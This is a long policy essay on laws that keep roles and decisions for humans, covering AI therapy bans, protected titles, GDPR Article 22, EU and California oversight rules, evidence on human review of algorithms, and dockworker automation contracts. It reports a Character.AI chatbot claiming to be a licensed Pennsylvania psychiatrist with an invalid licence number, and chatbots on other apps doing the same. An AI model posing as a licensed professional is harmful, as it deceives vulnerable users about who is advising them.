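The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. No individual or company may provide or advertise such services unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act defines a licensed professional as an "individual" with a state licence, which must mean a human being because the act mentions individuals and corporations separately. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty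 of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

Illinois therapists may use AI for appointments, billing and notes. They may also let it draft a treatment plan if they review and approve the draft. But they may not let it hold a therapeutic conversation with a client or detect the client's emotions, however closely they supervise it.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". This wording means a court doesn't have to decide whether software can practise psychology. Companies also may not call such a system a therapist or claim that it can provide professional care, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. A separate clause stops public schools from using AI to do the mental health work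 of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists the states that have since followed.

| State | What the law bars | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI programmed to provide mental health care, and claims that it can | July 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | August 2025 |
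| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | June 17, 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI presented as a qualified mental health professional | July 1, 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | August 12, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and independent treatment decisions by AI | January 1, 2027 |

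In April 2026, Idaho barred chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which found legislators considering similar limits in nursing and legal services. Both parties now pass such laws, but some may not last. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome", according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

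### When therapy becomes wellness

A company can sometimes avoid a law that reserves a role for a person by describing its product differently. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda as if it's a therapist* (Shastri, 2025) describes Earkick, a mental health app whose chatbot looks like a panda. The company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word because users were writing it in reviews and it helped people find the app. In September 2025 the company dropped the medical language again, changing "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", which did not require it to change the chatbot's conversations.

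Illinois and Nevada both exempt self-help products that do not purport to offer therapy. An exception like this is hard to avoid, because a strict reading of "improve" might otherwise cover a yoga class or a library book about grief. But under the exception, a company that could be fined for describing its product honestly can protect itself with a vaguer description.

General chatbots are a bigger gap. The law scholar Sara Gerke points out in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI mental health therapists* that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for conversations much like therapy. The phrase "specifically programmed" in Nevada's law probably excludes ChatGPT too. The makers of Ash, an app they presented as therapy, blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators. The makers have an obvious interest in the matter, but their complaint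 is fair, because someone who loses an app designed for mental health may switch to a general chatbot.

Two lawsuits in California could bring general chatbots within the older licensing laws. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) describes a suit in which David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and so broke the state's ban on practising medicine without a licence. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports a second suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy drug that was keeping her alive. These are only allegations, but if a court accepted the argument, a company could break the law through what its chatbot did for one patient, whatever the company called the chatbot. The company might then make the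 chatbot refuse many ordinary questions about medicines.

Friends don't need a license, so the law cannot reserve that role for people in this way. States concerned about AI companions instead regulate the chatbots' conversations with users. *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI therapy chatbots* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that New York requires companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line and to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

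China has similar rules for human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. It would also have barred companies from making the replacement of human company a design goal. Of all the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to protecting friendship, but it would be hard to enforce because a chatbot that is good company will replace some human company whether or not its maker intends it to.

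### Protected titles

Some legislatures have focused on what a machine may be called. California has long punished people who falsely claim to be doctors or nurses, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) notes that the old law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations misrepresented as medical providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes the title rules enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected term. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use is a separate violation, so a chatbot's maker could be penalized for every conversation in which the chatbot called itself a doctor.

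The Oregon Legislative Assembly's much shorter *House Bill 2748* (2025) forbids any "nonhuman entity" from using eight nursing titles, from nurse practitioner to certified nursing assistant, or their abbreviations. An earlier version of the bill (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2025) also listed the word "nurse" by itself, but the Senate's amendments removed it. The law took effect in January 2026, according to BillTrack50. A hospital that calls its software a "registered nurse" now breaks the law, but "AI nurse" is not on the list of forbidden titles.

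Laws that restrict professional titles would do little to keep roles human if AI were aligned. These laws punish deception, and an aligned system wouldn't falsely claim medical training. It could identify itself as software, give a diagnosis and comply fully with Oregon's law. Only a rule against the act itself, in this case diagnosing, would stop it.

Pennsylvania used both kinds of rule against Character.AI, a site where users build chatbots with personalities. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. He told the chatbot he felt sad and empty. It raised the possibility of depression, said it could assess whether medication might help, and claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, giving an invalid licence number. Users had already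 interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The state didn't need a new statute, because its Medical Practice Act already forbids any unlicensed person to practise medicine or claim to be authorised to. The state doesn't have to prove that anybody was hurt. The act's remedy is dated, because it bars an offender from practising "unless and until he has been duly licensed". Character Technologies, the company that runs the site, is a legal person and can obey an injunction, but it can't complete the medical training needed for a licence.

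Enforcement may be harder than winning the legal argument. Character.AI has over 18 million characters, according to the petition. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that when journalists at the news organisation Spotlight PA tried other companion apps, chatbots on five of them also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Character.AI had until September 1 to respond to the suit.

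### Teachers and lawyers

The California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024) requires only that the "instructor of record" for each community college course be a person with the minimum qualifications. Its first version would have banned the colleges from replacing teachers with AI and limited AI to a "peripheral tool", but some legislators would not support an explicit ban. A 2025 law extended the rule to other college posts, such as librarian and counsellor. The Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced by AI* announced a third measure, SB 928, which covers the state university system. GovBuddy (2026) records it as law from August 2026.

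These laws require a person to hold the post of instructor but don't require that person to do the teaching. SB 928 expressly allows university employees to use AI. A professor could be the instructor of record for a course in which software gave every lecture, answered every question and marked every essay. The requirement also sets no minimum number of professors, so one might in principle be responsible for courses that ten teach now. Union contracts and accreditation rules might prevent this, but the requirement alone wouldn't.

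Jurisdictions differ in how much legal work they reserve for lawyers. Most US states forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice about a particular person's situation, and in Florida unlicensed practice is a felony. England reserves only a short list of activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts. Anybody in England may give legal advice, so a chatbot can explain a lease to a tenant there without doing reserved work, but it can't legally call itself a solicitor because that title is reserved too.

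In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer paid to sort documents claimed overtime, which practising lawyers can't get. Both sides agreed that somebody doing only what a machine could do entirely is not practising law, and the appeals court let his claim proceed. If courts took that idea further, the broad American definitions of legal practice would cover less each time software improved, and lawyers would lose protection for the tasks software could take over, where they most need it.

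### Why a machine cannot hold the licence

Even if Illinois removed the word "individual" from its law, software couldn't become a therapist, because a licence gives its holder rights and duties and software can have neither. It cannot own the money to pay a fine, and a client cannot sue it. Legal personhood is the standing to have such rights and duties. Companies aren't human, but legislatures gave them legal personhood because it was useful.

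Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person, and British law requires each company to have at least one director who is. The directors could still follow an AI's advice on every vote. A shareholder who lost money could then sue the directors, even though they might not have made the decision themselves.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested whether the law accepts an AI as an inventor or author. He named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in patent applications around the world. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court read to mean a human. The UK Supreme Court also rejected his applications in 2023. In 2025 another US appeals court refused copyright for a picture that Thaler said a machine had made by itself, holding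 that the author must be human. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves one.

Companies can still use machines to invent under these rulings. The UK court suggested that the result might have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool. A drug company therefore has good reason to find an employee who contributed enough to a machine's discovery to be named as its inventor. If nobody did, the company may get no patent. The role of inventor stays human, but the company may need little more from the employee than a plausible claim to the idea.

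Several US states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a list that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects, which suggests that its legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to nature. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, forbidding anyone to marry one and barring them from serving as company directors or officers.

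### Laws that open roles

A state can let an AI system take on a role without recognizing it as a legal person. Utah let one renew prescriptions less than two years after denying AI personhood. State law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign agreements that relax particular rules for a company while officials monitor the results. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the start-up Doctronic charges patients about $4 to renew any of roughly 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. Painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder are excluded. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, but it refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

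Prescription renewal is a sensible place to begin, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and few doctors would miss the work. But the pilot still allows renewals without a human signature, and the decision to renew can be wrong, for example if a patient's kidneys have got worse since her last appointment. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) observes that states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

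Utah's HB 452 also allows chatbots to hold the sort of conversation a client would have with a licensed counsellor, as Lopopolo explains. The chatbot must say that it is AI, and its supplier may not sell users' health details or use what they say to target advertisements. A supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state has a defence against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. A product that is lawful in Utah could therefore bring its maker a fine of $10,000 per violation in Illinois.

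In 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a more radical bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act. It would let an AI system qualify as a "practitioner" who can prescribe drugs, provided that the Food and Drug Administration approved the system and the state concerned authorised it. An earlier version died in the previous Congress. The bill treats the prescriber as a product to test. Regulators could therefore retest each new version of the software, whereas a doctor qualifies once and can then prescribe for forty years.

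In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps people and small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and charges from £2 for a letter. The client approves each step, and the system may not propose case law, because chatbots tend to make it up. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm does.

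Garfield may take little work from lawyers at first. A plumber whose customer owes him £400 has little reason to hire a solicitor, because the fee for an hour or two could exceed the debt, and he usually couldn't recover it even if he won. Most such creditors write their own letters or give up. But a system that handles £400 debts well could presumably also handle £40,000 debts, which solicitors are now paid to recover. The regulator would then have to decide how many accountable solicitors a firm needs for each thousand cases.

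Legislatures have also been quick to relax a law of this kind when it blocked a popular product. In 1999 a federal court in Texas stopped the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases, ruling that selling it was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, provided it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

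### Whom licences protect

Supporters of licensing argue that clients can't judge practitioners themselves. A patient in a crisis, for example, can't tell good treatment from bad until it is too late, so the state checks therapists and can stop dangerous ones from practising. Critics reply that licences mostly protect licence holders by keeping out cheaper competitors. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence, though other estimates are lower.

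Both motives appear openly in the new laws. IDFPR, the agency that enforces the Illinois act, says in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that it will protect patients and "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". In NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers says it led the campaign there. The California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025) analysis lists the state's medical association and a health workers' union as sponsors of that bill. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026) quotes the union sponsors of SB 928, who call the bill essential "to protect jobs and preserve the human element". The state senate passed SB 928 by 37 votes to 0, and nobody had registered opposition.

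Groups that sponsor a bill can be right about the need for it even when they stand to benefit. Social workers, for example, may well be among the first to meet people harmed by a chatbot. But students who might have liked a cheaper course don't have a lobbyist, which helps explain how a bill can pass unopposed. The profession may also control enforcement. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of dentists ordered beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

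AI has not yet been shown to be safer than a licensed therapist. Shastri reports that in the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, people who used Therabot for eight weeks had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who didn't. A human monitored every exchange and stepped in when necessary. The trial compared the chatbot with going without it, so it did not test whether a therapist would have done better. For somebody who can't find or afford a therapist, however, going without is the relevant comparison. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear rather than analysis* warns that the ban could deny residents a treatment that turns out to be safe and effective.

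If AI did become demonstrably safer than human professionals, protecting clients would become a reason not to reserve the work for people. A law that let only doctors renew prescriptions would then harm patients whom AI would not have harmed, much as keeping a less accurate human judge would lead to more convictions of innocent people.

Clients would still need some protection. A careless doctor harms her own patients, but a faulty update could harm all of a system's users on the same day. Somebody independent would have to test each version and watch for unusual errors, and somebody would have to compensate the victims. These are good reasons to license the product and its maker, but not to require a human doctor at consultations. The state might still want to keep some doctors in practice in case the system failed.

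The argument for protecting incumbents would still apply, because it never depended on safety. Therapists would still need their income even if a machine were better at the job. But a legislator who relied on this argument alone would have to tell patients to accept worse treatment, or pay more for it, to preserve therapists' incomes. A subsidy could help therapists without denying patients the better treatment. People who think it wrong for a machine to treat someone in distress could also still defend the law, but most of these statutes don't mention that moral objection.

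A reservation may outlast the reason for it. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois agency, said that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can replicate "right now". That could change, but the law has no expiry date. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, complained that Illinois offered no clear way to prove an app safe and effective. Nevada ordered its education department to find a way to check the AI tools that school counsellors use, but its ban on therapy chatbots contains nothing similar. Either state could have written its ban to lapse once a system matched licensed therapists in a trial. Without such a clause, someone must persuade the legislature to repeal the ban, and the therapists it protects will have good reason to object.

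## Rights to reach a person and duties to keep one in the decision

A licensing law reserves a whole occupation for people, but other laws let a machine do nearly all of the work and require a person at only one point. When a bank's AI refuses a woman a loan, the law might entitle her to speak to a human employee, who may have no power to change the decision. It might entitle her to have an employee reconsider the refusal, who could reverse it, but this helps only customers who ask. Or it might require an employee to approve every refusal before the bank issues it, so that the employee also sees the cases of people who would never have complained.

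These rules create very different amounts of work. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a month, people would have to check all 10,000 decisions under a duty of approval, but might check only a couple of hundred under a right to reconsideration.

### A person on the phone

Spain passed a customer-service law in December 2025 that gives callers the right to ask for a person and stops companies from offering only automated answers. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity and water. It sets a target of answering 95% of requests within three minutes on average. Without that target, a company could leave anyone who asked for a person on hold for an hour.

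US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them on request to a human agent in the United States. Companies that moved call centres abroad could lose federal grants and loans, so the bill is meant to protect American jobs at least as much as to help callers.

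Neither measure would preserve many jobs if callers stopped asking for a person. Most people who demand a human agent today do so because the automated service has failed to understand them. If an AI corrected their bill in thirty seconds, few would ask for a person. Similarly, most job applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's trial chose the AI interviewer when they had a choice. The right would still matter to people who struggle to explain a problem to a machine, but even they would gain little from an agent who could only read out the system's decision.

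### Decisions that a machine may not take alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For many customers, Article 22 therefore works as a right to have a human reconsider a decision that a machine has already made.

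The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it, although the word "right" suggests that people have to claim it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

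As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the doubtful point in the SCHUFA case was whether a score could be a decision; nobody disputed that the scores were automatic. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost everyone with an inadequate score. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. Otherwise, Article 22 would have been easy to avoid, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know.

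The same court ruled on the subject again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to a regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to know. Without some explanation, she could not tell which fact to dispute, so a right to contest the decision would be of little use.

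Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision, so companies have a reason to involve one. A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that the person must actually deliberate. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

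Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the text. The rules now permit most such decisions, provided people can still ask for a human to intervene.

The European Commission proposed a similar change for the EU. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states approved their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but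 the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged in the EU.

### Oversight and approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that sort job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for benefits. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with enough training and authority.

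Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output of most high-risk systems, but it is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. These duties are not yet in force. Amendments the EU adopted on 29 June 2026 delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (Digital Policy Alert).

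California has come closer to requiring human approval. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive a notice that says software was the main basis for the decision and gives a human contact.

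National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and sees that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to fire her. A person can easily catch this kind of mistake because the missing fact is in a separate record.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he called it "overly broad" and objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. Business groups had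 particularly opposed including contractors, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The final law leaves contractors out, which excludes most of the state's ride-hailing drivers, even though an app already largely manages their work.

The law also never defines "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. Once someone shows that an employer used software in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules on review and notice. An employer with little record of human review therefore has an incentive to say that the software was only one of several considerations. The penalty is $500 per violation, though prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from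 the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms that the bill gives workers no right of their own to sue.

SB 947 requires a reviewer to check whether the software's output is right, but not whether dismissal is fair. If a warehouse worker was late nine times because the city cancelled his bus, the count of nine is accurate, and even a conscientious reviewer could comply with the law without considering why he was late.

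A companion law, AB 1979, is broader. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A nurse or doctor must therefore still decide what is best for the patient, as well as check the software for mistakes.

### How the reviewer's job becomes empty

A reviewer needs time to disagree. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account of how its system worked. But a law that required only a doctor's approval would allow a 1.2-second review, and an employer under pressure to cut costs would have little reason to give doctors longer.

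Reviewers with plenty of time may still defer to an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had been trained to use AI, knew enough medicine to do well without the advice, and were free to ignore it. One group received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases and scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group that received sound advice.

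People also tend to follow biased AI recommendations. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without biased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. An employer could therefore put a person in charge of every hiring decision and still get much of the bias that person was supposed to prevent.

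Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as AI improves. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, a reviewer who reads 50 a day has about one mistake to find each day. If it is wrong once in 5,000, she may work for months without finding any. She would be sensible to start trusting the system, but she would then probably miss the mistake when it came.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also concluded that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they use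 either. This would shift the burden from the clerk who has to use the system to the agency that buys it.

The clerk may otherwise take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and its makers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they did charge the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but Uber had assigned her to monitor a car that almost never required her to intervene.

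### Whether review reduces mistakes

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them usually helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Most of these experiments measured the effect of giving advice to a decision-maker. Reviewing a finished decision is somewhat different, but the result suggests that human review could worsen the decisions of a machine that outperforms people.

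Field evidence on overrides is similar. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better, so the quality of human review may depend heavily on who does it.

Even a competent reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. She corrects 100 of the 200 errors but introduces 294 new ones among the 9,800 correct decisions, so the total rises to 394, or 3.94% of cases.

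In general, if $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns, the final error rate is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

The same reviewer would be useful beside a worse machine.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 6% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 3.94% |
| 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the machine's error rate is 2%, she reduces mistakes only if she wrongly overturns fewer than about 1% of its correct decisions. If its error rate is 0.2%, she would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 0.1%. A reviewer who always deferred to the machine would add no mistakes but would also correct none, so there would be no point in paying her.

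The calculation weights every mistake equally, but lawmakers often have good reason not to. Under SB 947 the reviewer can stop a dismissal but isn't asked to find more people to fire. If 20 of 1,000 proposed dismissals were mistaken, the same reviewer would save 10 of those workers and also block about 29 justified dismissals. The review would increase the number of errors, but it would still be worthwhile if wrongly firing one person is worse than wrongly keeping three.

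Having people review fewer cases can also improve decisions. In a 2025 fact-checking experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. People also made less effort when the AI's prediction seemed certain. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and left the uncertain ones to people. A law requiring a person to approve every decision would prohibit this arrangement.

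Appeals are another way to choose which cases to review, and they use what the person affected knows. Suppose 200 of 10,000 credit refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, but only 1% of the others do, the reviewer sees 198 cases. If she is as accurate as before, she corrects 50 errors and makes about 3 new ones, leaving 153. So a right to reconsideration reduces errors, whereas a duty of approval nearly doubled them, and it takes about a fiftieth of the work.

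The numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if people with hopeless cases appeal as readily as people with good ones. Appeals also miss applicants who do not know they can complain or are too discouraged to try, and they miss loans the bank should have refused, since nobody appeals against those. But the example suggests that the rule that employs the most reviewers may be the worst for the people whose cases they review.

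### What else review is for

The official case for SB 947 was largely that machines make mistakes. McNerney's office pointed to workers fired by mistake, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) warned that such systems can be hazardous without proper oversight. These arguments would weaken as the systems improved. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, gave another reason when she asked the governor to protect "the dignity of work". A more accurate algorithm wouldn't obviously address that concern.

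The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined both kinds of reason in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concluded that none of four grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals, and harm to others. In most cases he would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". OQ could then ask a court whether the scoring system was accurate and free of unlawful discrimination, instead of needing a bank clerk to look at her application again.

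Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would help most borrowers more than a hurried clerk could, because correcting the system corrects everyone's score. But a borrower who is refused a loan would probably need an expert to show that the system was badly calibrated. She could much more easily explain to a clerk that the debt on her file belongs to her ex-husband.

Defenders of human review would add that she is owed a chance to explain this to somebody. A fired worker may want her manager to hear her side even if it changes nothing, and may feel insulted if the company never assigned anyone to consider her case. Giving her that chance might justify a few extra errors. But the person harmed by those errors should have some say in the matter, which favours a right that she can use or decline over a duty that applies to everybody. It also matters whether anyone listens. A reviewer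 who signs off in 1.2 seconds shows her no more respect than the software did, and presenting that signature as real review is arguably worse.

Accountability gives a stronger reason for human involvement, because the AI in these cases usually serves the other side. A lender's aligned AI does what the lender intends, and that may be what the borrower is complaining about. A human reviewer employed by the lender only partly solves this, since she serves the lender too and could lose her job for being generous. She might still refuse to carry out a cruel policy, or might tell a journalist about it, while an AI that reliably did as the lender wished would do neither. An appeal to an independent body would protect the borrower better, even if that body used AI to examine the evidence.

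Appeals can show that a rule is wrong even when the machine has applied it correctly. A company's policy may allow dismissal after nine late arrivals, but a hundred appeals from workers whose buses were cancelled may persuade someone to change it. That person needs authority over the policy, which reviewers of individual cases rarely have. A company might need only two or three people with that authority, even if its software made every decision about fifty thousand workers.

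## Labour contracts, job mandates and wage subsidies

A right to appeal helps a worker whom an algorithm fires by mistake, but not one whose employer no longer needs a person in the job. Some unions have kept such jobs anyway. They do best where a small group of workers can stop a much larger business. The union strikes or threatens to, and the employer signs a contract that limits its use of machines for a few years.

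### Three contracts that end in 2030

In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts held their first coastwide strike since 1977 and shut down container shipping for three days. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that ports are a chokepoint in world trade, so even a short strike is very expensive. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract, which raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years (Fortune, 2025).

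Rules on cranes were harder to negotiate than pay. The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, bans fully automated terminals and equipment "devoid of human interaction" until September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. It allows remote operation of the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but requires at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

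A port that wants other new technology must first agree with the union on how many people will work with it. The two sides have 120 days to settle this locally and a joint committee has another 30, after which an arbitrator decides. The port may not buy the equipment until this process ends. The union can therefore delay the technology and secure some jobs, but it usually can't veto it. A port that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

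The contract also pays dockworkers for work they no longer do. Dockworkers used to handle cargo piece by piece, but containers let shippers pack it inland. In 1960 the union won a royalty on each ton of cargo that its members had not packed or unpacked. Two royalties of a dollar a ton still go to workers as extra wages, and other levies pay for health care and similar benefits.

Port employers say automation can increase work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal whose daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200 after modern cranes almost doubled its volume. But some of the extra containers may have come from other ports, so this example does not show whether dock work grew overall.

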